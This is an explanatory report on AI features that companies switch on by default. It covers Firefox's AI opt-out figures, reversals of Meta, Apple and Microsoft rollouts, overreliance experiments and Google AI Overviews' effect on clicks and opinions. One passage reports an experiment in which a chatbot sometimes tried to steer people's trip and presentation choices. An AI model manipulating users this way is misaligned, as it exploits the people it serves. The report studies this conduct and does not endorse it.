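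Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, gives no figures for translation, so the evidence that users valued it is thin. They may have valued it because it solves a problem they can see on the screen and because many people don't think of it as AI. Firefox users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI, and Enzor-DeMeo suspects that people are divided partly because those features create new content.

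Mozilla built AI Controls, a settings page for turning off some or all of Firefox's AI features, after a backlash against Enzor-DeMeo's plans to bring AI into the browser. Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used it". In the months after its release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features, so at most about 4% turned anything off.

Mozilla has an interest in how people read these numbers. It builds AI features, so a low opt-out rate suggests that users accept them. It also markets Firefox as the browser that gives people a choice, so the switch itself is good publicity. The essay doesn't state the number of users, the exact period or how Mozilla counted someone as having turned a feature off. But Enzor-DeMeo calls it a mistake to read the figures as proof that people love AI, and he cites a Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident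 that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

The simplest explanation for the low rate is that people liked the features or didn't mind them. Someone who never opens an AI tool may also see no reason to remove it.

Inertia and unawareness could produce the same figures. Suppose 30% of Firefox users would prefer to have at least one AI feature off. An opt-out rate of 4% would mean only about one in seven of them had acted. That is plausible, because many users may never have opened the settings page. However, in a March 2026 Usercentrics survey of 11,000 consumers, reported by PPC Land, roughly one in four said they had cancelled a subscription, switched providers or cut spending over how a company used their data for AI. Usercentrics sells tools for managing consent, though, and the survey concerned data use rather than unwanted features.

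A randomised experiment could separate the explanations. Mozilla could assign new users by lot to one of four versions of Firefox:

- AI features start on, and the off switch is in the settings.
- AI features start on, and a message on the first day shows people where the switch is. If far more people turn features off in this group, many in the first group probably didn't know they could.
- AI features start off, and the switch is in the settings. Comparing this group with the first gives the share of default-followers.
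- Firefox asks people whether they want AI features, with nothing preselected. Their answers show what people choose when they have to think about it.

The answer depends on how many people say yes when asked, as well as on the gap between on and off. For example, if 96% of people keep the features when they start on and 40% turn them on when they start off, then 56% follow the default. If 90% say yes when asked, most of that 56% are content with the features but wouldn't have looked for them. If only 45% say yes, nearly all of the 56% would have declined the features if asked.

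Mozilla would also need to record whether people used the features and ask them again after a few weeks, since trying a product can change what people want, as it did with Bing. It should count people who left Firefox, too, because those who switched browsers to avoid AI don't appear among those who turned it off.

Comparable figures from other companies are hard to find. 9to5Mac wrote that the "vast majority" of people with a suitable device had probably enabled Apple Intelligence before it became the default, but this was a guess. If it was right, the new default affected few people; otherwise, it may have turned the feature on for many who had already declined it.

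### Why companies switch features on

Companies tend to explain a default by describing what the feature does for users. Meta, for example, said it had wanted account tagging to be "a useful creative tool". That can be a good reason for a default, because people don't browse settings menus looking for new features and may never try one they have to turn on themselves.

Some features barely work unless they are on by default. If Meta had asked Instagram users for permission first, nobody would have been available to tag on launch day. This may be why Meta withdrew the tagging function instead of making it opt-in, which CAA and SAG-AFTRA had wanted, though Meta hasn't said so.

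Companies can also make money from wide use. Meta said in its launch post that Muse Image was free for everyday creation, that people could pay for a subscription to create more, and that advertisers would get the model within weeks. Microsoft had put Recall at the centre of its pitch for Copilot+ PCs, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is already backing down on its most controversial AI feature*. A selling point is harder to show a customer if it starts switched off. In *iOS and iPadOS 18.3 Tweak Apple Intelligence and Add a Few Features*, MacStories expected adoption to increase once Apple Intelligence became the default. In its release notes, Apple explained how to turn the suite off but gave no reason for turning it on by default.

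Companies have a clearer data motive when the default lets them train AI on users' posts, because a platform that asked first would almost certainly have less to train on. The British consumer group Which? reports that Meta trains its generative models on adults' public photos, captions and posts unless they object, and that Meta says the aim is to help its AI create more authentic images, videos and text. Surfshark, a cybersecurity company, found in May 2026 that eight of the ten most popular social media platforms had AI training on by default. Opting out took 3 to 5 actions on Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest, 8 on Facebook and Instagram, and 19 on TikTok. Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, offered no way to opt out.

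Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that technology firms face "a huge imperative" to release new features first. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of the Muse Image launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "aggressive pricing" for another new model compared with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) wrote that companies had been rushing generative AI into every product by reflex for two years, and that an AI feature in Google Earth had lasted one day.

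But competition can also favour caution. Enzor-DeMeo argues that giving people control is the most compelling thing Firefox can offer while other companies force AI on their users. In March 2026 Microsoft promised to make Windows faster and more reliable. Helm (2026), an analyst who follows the company, welcomed the promise as a possible turn away from "AI flash".

None of these statements mentions an internal target for how many people should use a feature. Such targets may well exist, and would help explain why a company prefers opt-out, but the public record here mostly supports inferences based on what companies stood to gain. According to PPC Land, Meta has not said whether its defaults reflect a deliberate strategy or separate, hurried decisions.

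### What made companies change course

| Rollout | What went wrong | Who objected | What changed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Image | Strangers could make AI pictures from people's photos without asking | Instagram users, campaigners, a talent agency, an actors' union | Meta withdrew account tagging | Three days after launch |
| Meta's advertising tool | A deformed bicycle appeared in an advert | REI | REI removed the advert | About a week after it began to run |
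| Apple's news summaries | False headlines appeared under real logos | The BBC, other media outlets, press groups | Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps | About a month after the BBC complained |
| Recall | Malware could have stolen stored snapshots | Security researchers, then the wider public | Microsoft made Recall opt-in | Within weeks of the announcement, before release |

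Companies acted fastest in response to public anger. It helped that some of the people objecting to Muse Image had large audiences. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reported that one of them, the actor Hannah Einbinder, urged Instagram users to turn the setting off. Apple took longer to act on a plainer error, a false report that a named man had shot himself, even though the complaint came from one of the world's best-known news organisations. A small local newspaper with the same complaint might have waited even longer.

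Regulators played little visible part in any of these reversals. *Meta muzzles Muse* (AdNews, 2026) reports that Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, criticised Muse Image and opted out of it, but this was political pressure rather than enforcement. Where the law had an effect, it changed how easy it was to opt out but left the default in place. PPC Land reports that a German court let Meta train on public profile data after the company agreed to cut the steps for objecting from eight clicks to three and to exclude people under 18. Surfshark still counted eight actions to opt out on Facebook and Instagram in 2026, though it may have counted differently or tested the apps outside the area the concessions covered.

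No company in the table said that it had acted because a measured error rate was too high. Apple's suspension followed a handful of false headlines that people had photographed and shared. A year later, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) measured errors in the Apple model behind the summaries, using 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian.

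In another test, AI Forensics used 70,000 short texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The model picked one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, so about half of all summaries contained a stereotyped guess. In 900 other ambiguous social situations, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. A Google model a third of its size did so 6% of the time, which suggests Apple could have done better with a model small enough to run on a phone.

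The researchers wrote these texts to be ambiguous and accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers, so the rates don't measure how often real notifications go wrong. The tests did find a kind of error that the public is unlikely to notice and complain about. Anyone who follows the news could see that the Mangione headline was false, but a summary that mentions someone's ethnicity may be accurate. Its reader would have to compare hundreds of others to discover that the model omits ethnicity more often when the person is white.

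## Does showing AI output automatically make people accept more of its mistakes?

News reports about a rollout don't show how many people believed a false headline on their lock screen. In an experiment, researchers can give people an AI system that makes known mistakes, show its answers automatically to some and only on request to others, and count how many mistakes each group accepts.

There are good reasons to expect people to accept more mistakes when AI output appears automatically than when they have to ask for it. People tend to judge later information against what they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. Checking an answer also takes effort, and someone who already has a plausible one may not bother. But automatic display also shows correct answers to people who would never have asked for them, so underreliance, or failing to use correct AI output, matters too.

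### The meal-planning experiment

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed answers from 199 US adults about photos of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options.

A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them. The researchers set it to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two versions of the task, the suggestion appeared automatically with the photo. Three other versions made it slower to accept:

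- On-demand display: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Deciding first: participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- Waiting: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Researchers call designs like these cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. For comparison, some participants had no AI. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient to replace.

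| | No AI | Automatic display | Slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Automatic display led people to accept more mistakes. On questions where the AI was wrong, people without AI help got 49% right, and people who saw its suggestion automatically got 8% right. The slower designs recovered a little under half of that loss. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the difference in overreliance was smaller (30% versus 26%) and not statistically significant.

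The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from on-demand display. The figures combine all three slower designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. Each participant also saw only three wrong suggestions per design, which made any differences hard to detect.

### How accurate must the AI be for automatic display to win?

Overall accuracy was almost the same under automatic display and the slower designs, although the slower designs did much better when the AI was wrong. They must therefore have done worse when it was right. The averages in the table imply how much worse. If *x* is the share of correct answers when the AI is right, then

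Automatic display: 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so *x* ≈ 0.72

Slower designs: 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, so *x* ≈ 0.67

Automatic display was thus about 5 percentage points better when the AI was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong. If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, automatic display gives more correct answers overall when

0.05*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 0.79. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would get about 69% of answers right under automatic display and 65% under the slower designs. With one that is right 60% of the time, the figures would be 46% and 51%.

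This illustration is built from averages, and small errors in them can change the result a lot. If the slower designs' true overall accuracy were 59% instead of 57%, which is well within the margin of error, the break-even point would be 89%. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way. They may not, since earlier face-matching research found that people relied more on accurate systems even when they hadn't been told the accuracy rate.

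The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. If a wrong answer suggested by the AI does five times as much harm as one that results from missing good advice, the break-even point rises to 95%. That weighting might be reasonable for a medicine dose, but probably not for a dinner recipe.

### When only the display changes

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of on-demand display. In its first experiment, 80 people living in Germany looked at 160 pairs of faces and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Each participant saw an AI system's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

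Participants asked for the AI's verdict on about 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy was about the same whether the verdict appeared automatically or only on request. When the AI was right, they did slightly better with automatic display. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better with on-demand display, but that difference was not statistically significant. The AI was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

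The similar totals combined two opposite effects. When participants didn't ask for the verdict, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its corrections. When they asked, they were more likely to agree with the verdict than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure and would have been more open to advice on those pairs anyway, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that asking makes people more trusting.

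A button protects people less if they press it nearly every time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. They chose these questions because the language model in the experiments almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. One experiment offered the AI's answer on request, and the next showed it automatically. These are the results for participants with no money at stake:

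| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Under both arrangements, people with access to AI almost never admitted that they didn't know. They also got fewer questions right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. In an earlier experiment in the series, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

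The results for the two kinds of display were similar, probably because participants with the button used it on about 5.3 of the six questions. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so the difference between 11% and 7% could have other causes. But the experiments were otherwise almost identical and drew on the same online pool of participants.

Paying people to be accurate helped at least as much as making them click to see the AI output. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16% with AI on request and from 7% to 14% with automatic display. The 16% and 14% were still well below the 27% that participants got right with the same payments and no AI.

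The button's effect therefore seems to depend on how much people think they know. Most people can form their own view of two faces, but few remember the colour of a cartoon turtle. People who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the answer either, so an extra click might do little to stop them accepting a false one. But a search page also shows links, which could change what people do.

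### Making people think first

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer should limit anchoring. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 participants in another face-matching experiment. In one arrangement, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. In another, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own.

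People got about 92% of pairs right with automatic display and 93% when they decided first, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, people did worse if they decided first. Judging from the published figures, their final answers then matched its mistakes about 38% of the time, compared with about 28% with automatic display.

Participants had already made the same mistake as the AI in roughly 26 of those 38 percentage points, so they saw no disagreement that might have made them reconsider. In the other 12, they had been right but changed their answer after seeing the AI's verdict, and only these cases clearly show people accepting an AI mistake. When the AI's output is displayed automatically, nobody can tell the two kinds of case apart, because participants never gave an independent answer.

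Deciding first did help when the AI was right, because its disagreement alerted people to their own errors. A break-even calculation with these figures shows the slower design doing better if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time, whereas in the meal-planning experiment a more accurate AI favoured automatic display. The overall difference was small in both experiments, so neither threshold is a safe basis for a design rule. The details of the slower design matter, including whether people get a second look when they agree with the AI.

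Other experiments have tested ways to make people think harder about AI output that would appear anyway. They test whether a company could keep automatic display and add a safeguard, but they don't isolate the effect of displaying output automatically.

The results are mixed. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tried three forcing designs with 373 participants who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a hint of the same problem on the full meal-planning task, where the slower designs significantly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking when the AI was wrong, but not those who enjoy it less.

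Extra effort doesn't always add protection, either. In their own experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, people followed 72% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the writing.

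The timing of a pause may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which the type of pause depended on how much participants trusted the AI. When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the recommendation made people's reliance more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation did not help. This may be because people can't check a recommendation until they have seen it. But the two pauses were used at different levels of trust, so the experiment doesn't compare them directly.

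Asking people a well-chosen question can also reduce overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose its safeguard by asking users might choose the less effective one.

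### When people ignore good advice

Forcing functions, which make an AI's answer harder to accept, can lead people to miss good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these functions reduce reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

People sometimes ignore good advice even when they can see it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised their students effectively. The AI was right 80% of the time. The trained tutors, who could see the AI's answers, got 70% right, and the others, who could see them too, got 74%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

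Yet both groups accepted too many of the AI's mistakes. On the questions the AI got wrong, the tutors' error rate rose from 52% without AI to 66% with it, and the other participants' rose from 54% to 76%. The tutors followed bad advice less often than the other participants, but they also rejected good advice more often. The same person can evidently rely on AI too much and too little within a few minutes.

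One cause of underreliance is overconfidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how good their own information was. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. So someone can check less carefully because an AI is there and still give its answer too little weight.

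Showing an AI's answer automatically might help people who underrate the AI. Many people don't ask for help when they need it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional explanations. The paper describes a system that used changes in the skin's electrical activity and mouse movements to try to detect when someone was struggling, then offered an explanation from a language model.

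In a test with 32 people, 62% of answers were correct when help was well timed, compared with 41% when it came at random or at the wrong moments. The experiment did not compare well-timed help with help on request, so it shows the value of good timing rather than of automatic display in general. Most default-on features have much less information about whether the user needs them. For example, an AI summary of a two-line email appears whether or not the reader needs it.

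Constant advice may also tire people. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received it on only some decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. The advice was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, so neither group received better recommendations.

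People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it was offered selectively. When the advice was constant, their acceptance declined over time. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less of the advice when it was offered selectively. Constant advice by default could therefore lead confident users to ignore good advice while giving less confident users useful support.

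Mayer observes in *Please Don't Turn Me Off* that people routinely turn off AI advice, especially when they didn't ask for it. Yet few Firefox users turned off any AI feature. Perhaps advice that interrupts a decision annoys people more than a browser feature they can leave unopened.

A company might also avoid slower designs because it expects users to dislike them, but the meal-planning experiment offers only limited evidence of this. People rated the slower designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for automatic display. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not statistically significant. A clearer pattern was that individuals who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

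### Ready-made drafts

Many default-on features suggest the rest of a sentence or draft a reply instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Accepting a suggestion may take a single keystroke, while rejecting it means writing the text oneself. A person can also accept part of a draft and change the rest, which makes mistakes harder to count than with pairs of faces.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and wrote two responses to it. Some saw an AI suggestion beside the text editor, which was a complete answer for one response and an outline for the other. Writers who saw the complete answer produced text closer to it in wording and tone than those who wrote without AI did.

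That shows influence, but not necessarily overreliance. Welzel and Vincent checked the suggestions beforehand and included no errors, so writers who borrowed from the suggestions were not accepting mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show whether complete drafts influence people more than outlines do, because each format was used for a different task.

A better test of default-on drafting would use drafts with a few planted errors, such as a wrong date or a promise the writer never meant to make. Some participants would find the draft already in the reply box, and others would have to ask for it. The researchers could then count the errors in the messages people sent. They should also count the errors in messages written without a draft, since people make mistakes on their own too.

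### More accurate models and rarer mistakes

AI systems have improved since 2021. For example, when Marcoccia and colleagues tried the six film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered five correctly, although all of them failed the hardest one. An experiment in which the AI is nearly always wrong can show how people respond to mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how often current products mislead them.

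Better accuracy should reduce the number of mistakes people accept from a given number of answers. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and people accept 64% of its wrong answers, as they did under automatic display in the meal-planning experiment. They would then accept 160 mistakes per 1,000 answers. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 answers, so people would accept fewer mistakes even if they stopped checking.

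But a default can also increase the number of answers people see. In the first face-matching experiment, people saw nearly four times as many AI verdicts when these appeared automatically as when they had to ask for them. If a default-on feature showed four times as many answers at 95% accuracy, and people accepted them all, they would accept 200 mistakes instead of 160. They would also receive far more correct answers, so they wouldn't necessarily be worse off.

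AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when an AI rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. Expertise may not prevent this. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians tended to follow an advanced language model even when it was wrong. Research has also found that people make less effort when an AI is confident, so if a more accurate model is confident more often, people may check it less often.

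However, high accuracy doesn't always make people careless. The face-matching AI was right 92.5% of the time, yet people still rejected about 72% of its wrong verdicts when the verdicts were shown automatically. They could compare the two faces themselves. Readers of an AI summary often can't see the evidence without opening another page, and a false sentence may look just like a true one. So the face-matching result may apply more to captions on a photo than to summaries of medical advice.

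To settle this question, researchers would need to vary both how often the AI is right and whether its answers appear automatically. The most accurate systems would be the hardest to study because their errors are rare. In the first face-matching experiment, each participant saw 12 wrong verdicts in 160 pairs. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, each would have to judge 1,200 pairs to see that many. Few volunteers would do that, but companies with millions of users could quickly collect as many cases by randomly varying the default and checking a sample of answers for errors.

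## Does placing AI answers at the top of the page change what people click and believe?

In the experiments on meals and faces, people had little to go on besides an AI suggestion. On a search page with an AI Overview, they can check the summary using the links below it. Researchers now have good evidence on how these summaries affect clicks and some evidence on how they affect opinions, but they know much less about how often people accept a summary that is wrong.

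### When the summaries appear

Google says more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. It says it shows one when it expects the summary to add something to the ordinary results and is confident in its quality, but it doesn't publish the criteria. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tried to infer them by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 65% for searches that began with a question word and under 10% for the rest. It was also higher for health (27%) than for politics (7.5%).

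People see summaries more often than the overall figure suggests. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and many were only two words long. Searches that short rarely trigger a summary. In a sample of ordinary people's searches from early 2026, about 41% triggered one.

The summary usually sits above all the other results, and Google still offers no setting that turns it off.

### An experiment that removed them

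Simply comparing searches that produce a summary with searches that don't would be misleading. Someone who types the name of their bank will probably get no summary and will click a link. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may get a summary, but might not have clicked anything even without one.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by removing AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. They recruited 1,065 American adults who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and used a browser extension to record their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted each AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

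The table shows the average number of clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites. The first row comes from the June 2026 revision of the paper, as PPC Land reported it, and the other rows come from the April draft.

| Type of search | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered a summary | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
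| No summary triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When a summary appeared, it cut clicks by 39.8%. The last row is a check on the method, because it covers pages where the extension had nothing to remove. The two groups clicked about equally often on those pages.

The summaries also increased zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results. Among searches that trigger a summary, 54% ended without a click when the summary was removed and 73% when it was shown, so the summary led to about 19 more zero-click searches per 100.

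Most searches don't trigger a summary, so the effect on search as a whole is smaller. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with summaries and 0.64 without, a fall of about a fifth. They searched about as often either way, so they didn't make up for the lost clicks with extra searches.

After the first two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people who began to see summaries clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. Sen said in an interview that about 60% of participants still had the extension at that point, so the second round is weaker evidence than the first. But it makes chance differences between the original groups a less likely explanation for the first result.

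The drop in clicks came from informational searches, where people want to learn something. The researchers detected no effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, although they had fewer of those to study.

The effect was larger among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable using AI tools, but not significantly larger among people who said they trusted AI-generated information. This is another sign that people's stated trust does not always match their behaviour, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

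### How much does position matter?

Removing an AI summary from the top of the page raised clicks by 88%, from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing one from lower down made no measurable difference. The first ordinary result gained the most clicks, nearly doubling from 0.12 to 0.23 per search.

The researchers randomised whether people saw a summary, but Google chose where each one appeared, so this evidence that prominence matters is weaker than it looks. Google may put a summary lower on the page when it expects people to want a link, and that summary might have had little effect wherever it appeared.

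The table shows that, with the summaries removed, people clicked 0.60 times per search where the summary would have been at the top and 0.69 times where it would have been lower. The two kinds of search therefore seem fairly similar when there is no summary on the page. They could still differ in how well a short text answers them, and fewer than a fifth of the summaries appeared lower down. An experiment that moved the same summary up and down the page would show whether position affects clicks, but not how many people would turn the summaries on if they were off by default.

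### Hardly anyone noticed

At the end of the two weeks, over 95% of people in both groups said they hadn't noticed a change in their search results or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who were unsure and found that none had guessed what the extension did.

People whose summaries had disappeared were also just as satisfied with Google Search as the other group. Both groups rated the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people read a summary because it is in the most prominent spot, but don't look for it when it is gone.

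That is a reasonable reading, but the ratings may not capture small gains in convenience. As Agarwal acknowledged, people gave them after two weeks and may have forgotten such gains. Few people would remember in a survey that they saved ten seconds on a search, but that is still worth something, especially when billions of people do it.

Ratings would also fail to capture some harms, because a person who believes a false summary has no reason to be dissatisfied. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that users would badly miss AI Overviews, but it is weak evidence about whether the summaries leave them better or worse informed.

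### The group sent to AI Mode

The people sent to AI Mode did notice. Many more of them uninstalled the extension, and some installed other extensions that made Google show plain links again, using the same method as UDM14. The researchers counted people as having left the experiment the first time they did this.

Among those who stayed, people with AI Mode clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people with ordinary Google. They also rated overall satisfaction and information quality more than a point lower on a five-point scale. These ratings probably understate how much people disliked AI Mode, since those who disliked it most were the most likely to leave. For the same reason, the difference in clicks isn't a reliable estimate of what would happen if Google gave AI Mode to everyone.

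The contrast fits the search engine experiment, where people tended to keep a default they never thought about. An AI answer above the usual links is easy to tolerate, but replacing the whole page made people think about the default, and some went to considerable trouble to avoid it.

### Google's reply

Google doesn't accept that AI Overviews harm the web. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, said in 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Liz Reid, who runs Search, has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality and that the summaries mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. If she is right, people would lose little by skipping those visits.

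In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether the summaries mostly removed worthless clicks. If so, the group without summaries should have made more of them. But in both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and about four in ten clicks led back to the results page. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the websites.

The test should have been able to detect a large difference. The extra clicks made up about 40% of all clicks in the group without summaries (0.25 out of 0.62). Suppose 18% of the other clicks ended within ten seconds, but the extra ones were twice as likely to. The group's average would then have been

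0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 36% ≈ 25%

instead of 18%.

Google may be measuring something else. Sen pointed out that the extension could not track whether people later bought anything, and that Google has far more data. But Search Engine Journal reports that Google has not published the data behind its claim.

Google has less to lose from the missing clicks than publishers do. Clicks on sponsored links did not measurably change in the experiment, though they were too rare for the researchers to rule out a small effect. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study, at least half of the pages the summaries cited carried display adverts, which earn nothing from people who don't visit. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) explains that Google has begun to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features. Opting out won't bring back many visitors, though, if a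 summary of other sites' pages still appears at the top of the results.

### The Pew browsing data

An earlier observational study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar pattern. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

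These percentages are much lower than those in the experiment, partly because Pew looked only at the next page each person opened. But the relative difference is similar. In the Pew data, the share of visits with a click was 47% lower when a summary appeared, and in the experiment, the share of searches with a click was 41% lower.

Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed and its set of searches skewed, and the study does have weaknesses. Pew couldn't choose who saw a summary. The difference remained after adjusting for the length and wording of the search, but other differences between searches could explain part of it. Pew also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after people had seen them, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary since. The study's main strength is its sample, which the polling firm Ipsos recruited by post to represent the American public.

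The experiment now provides better evidence of cause and effect. In both studies, people rarely clicked the links cited in the summary. Agarwal and Sen found that these links accounted for about 8% of clicks. If that figure is for pages with summaries, it comes to about three clicks per 100 searches.

### Do the summaries change people's opinions?

Clicks don't show what people came to believe. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs more directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, how they intended to behave and which policies they supported.

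The table shows how far people moved towards the summary's position, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| | Summary vs none (benefits) | Summary vs none (harms) | Top vs middle (benefits) | Top vs middle (harms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intentions | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

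Seeing a single page with a summary shifted attitudes modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who read a summary about benefits was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

The effects on intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries about harms shifted both, while summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either. This difference may be due to chance, since a direct comparison found no significant gap between the two kinds of summary.

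Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle had a small additional effect on attitudes, but the researchers detected no additional effect on intentions or policy support. If the comparison with no summary weights the two placements equally, a summary in the middle had between half and two-thirds as much effect on attitudes as one at the top.

This differs from the click data, where summaries lower on the page seemed to make no difference. People in an experiment may read the whole page because a researcher has asked them to look at it, whereas many people never scroll that far in everyday use. Position may therefore affect whether people see a summary more than how much it persuades them once they have read it.

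Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI. People who know little about an issue are also more likely to look it up, so the effect on real searchers could be larger than the average effect.

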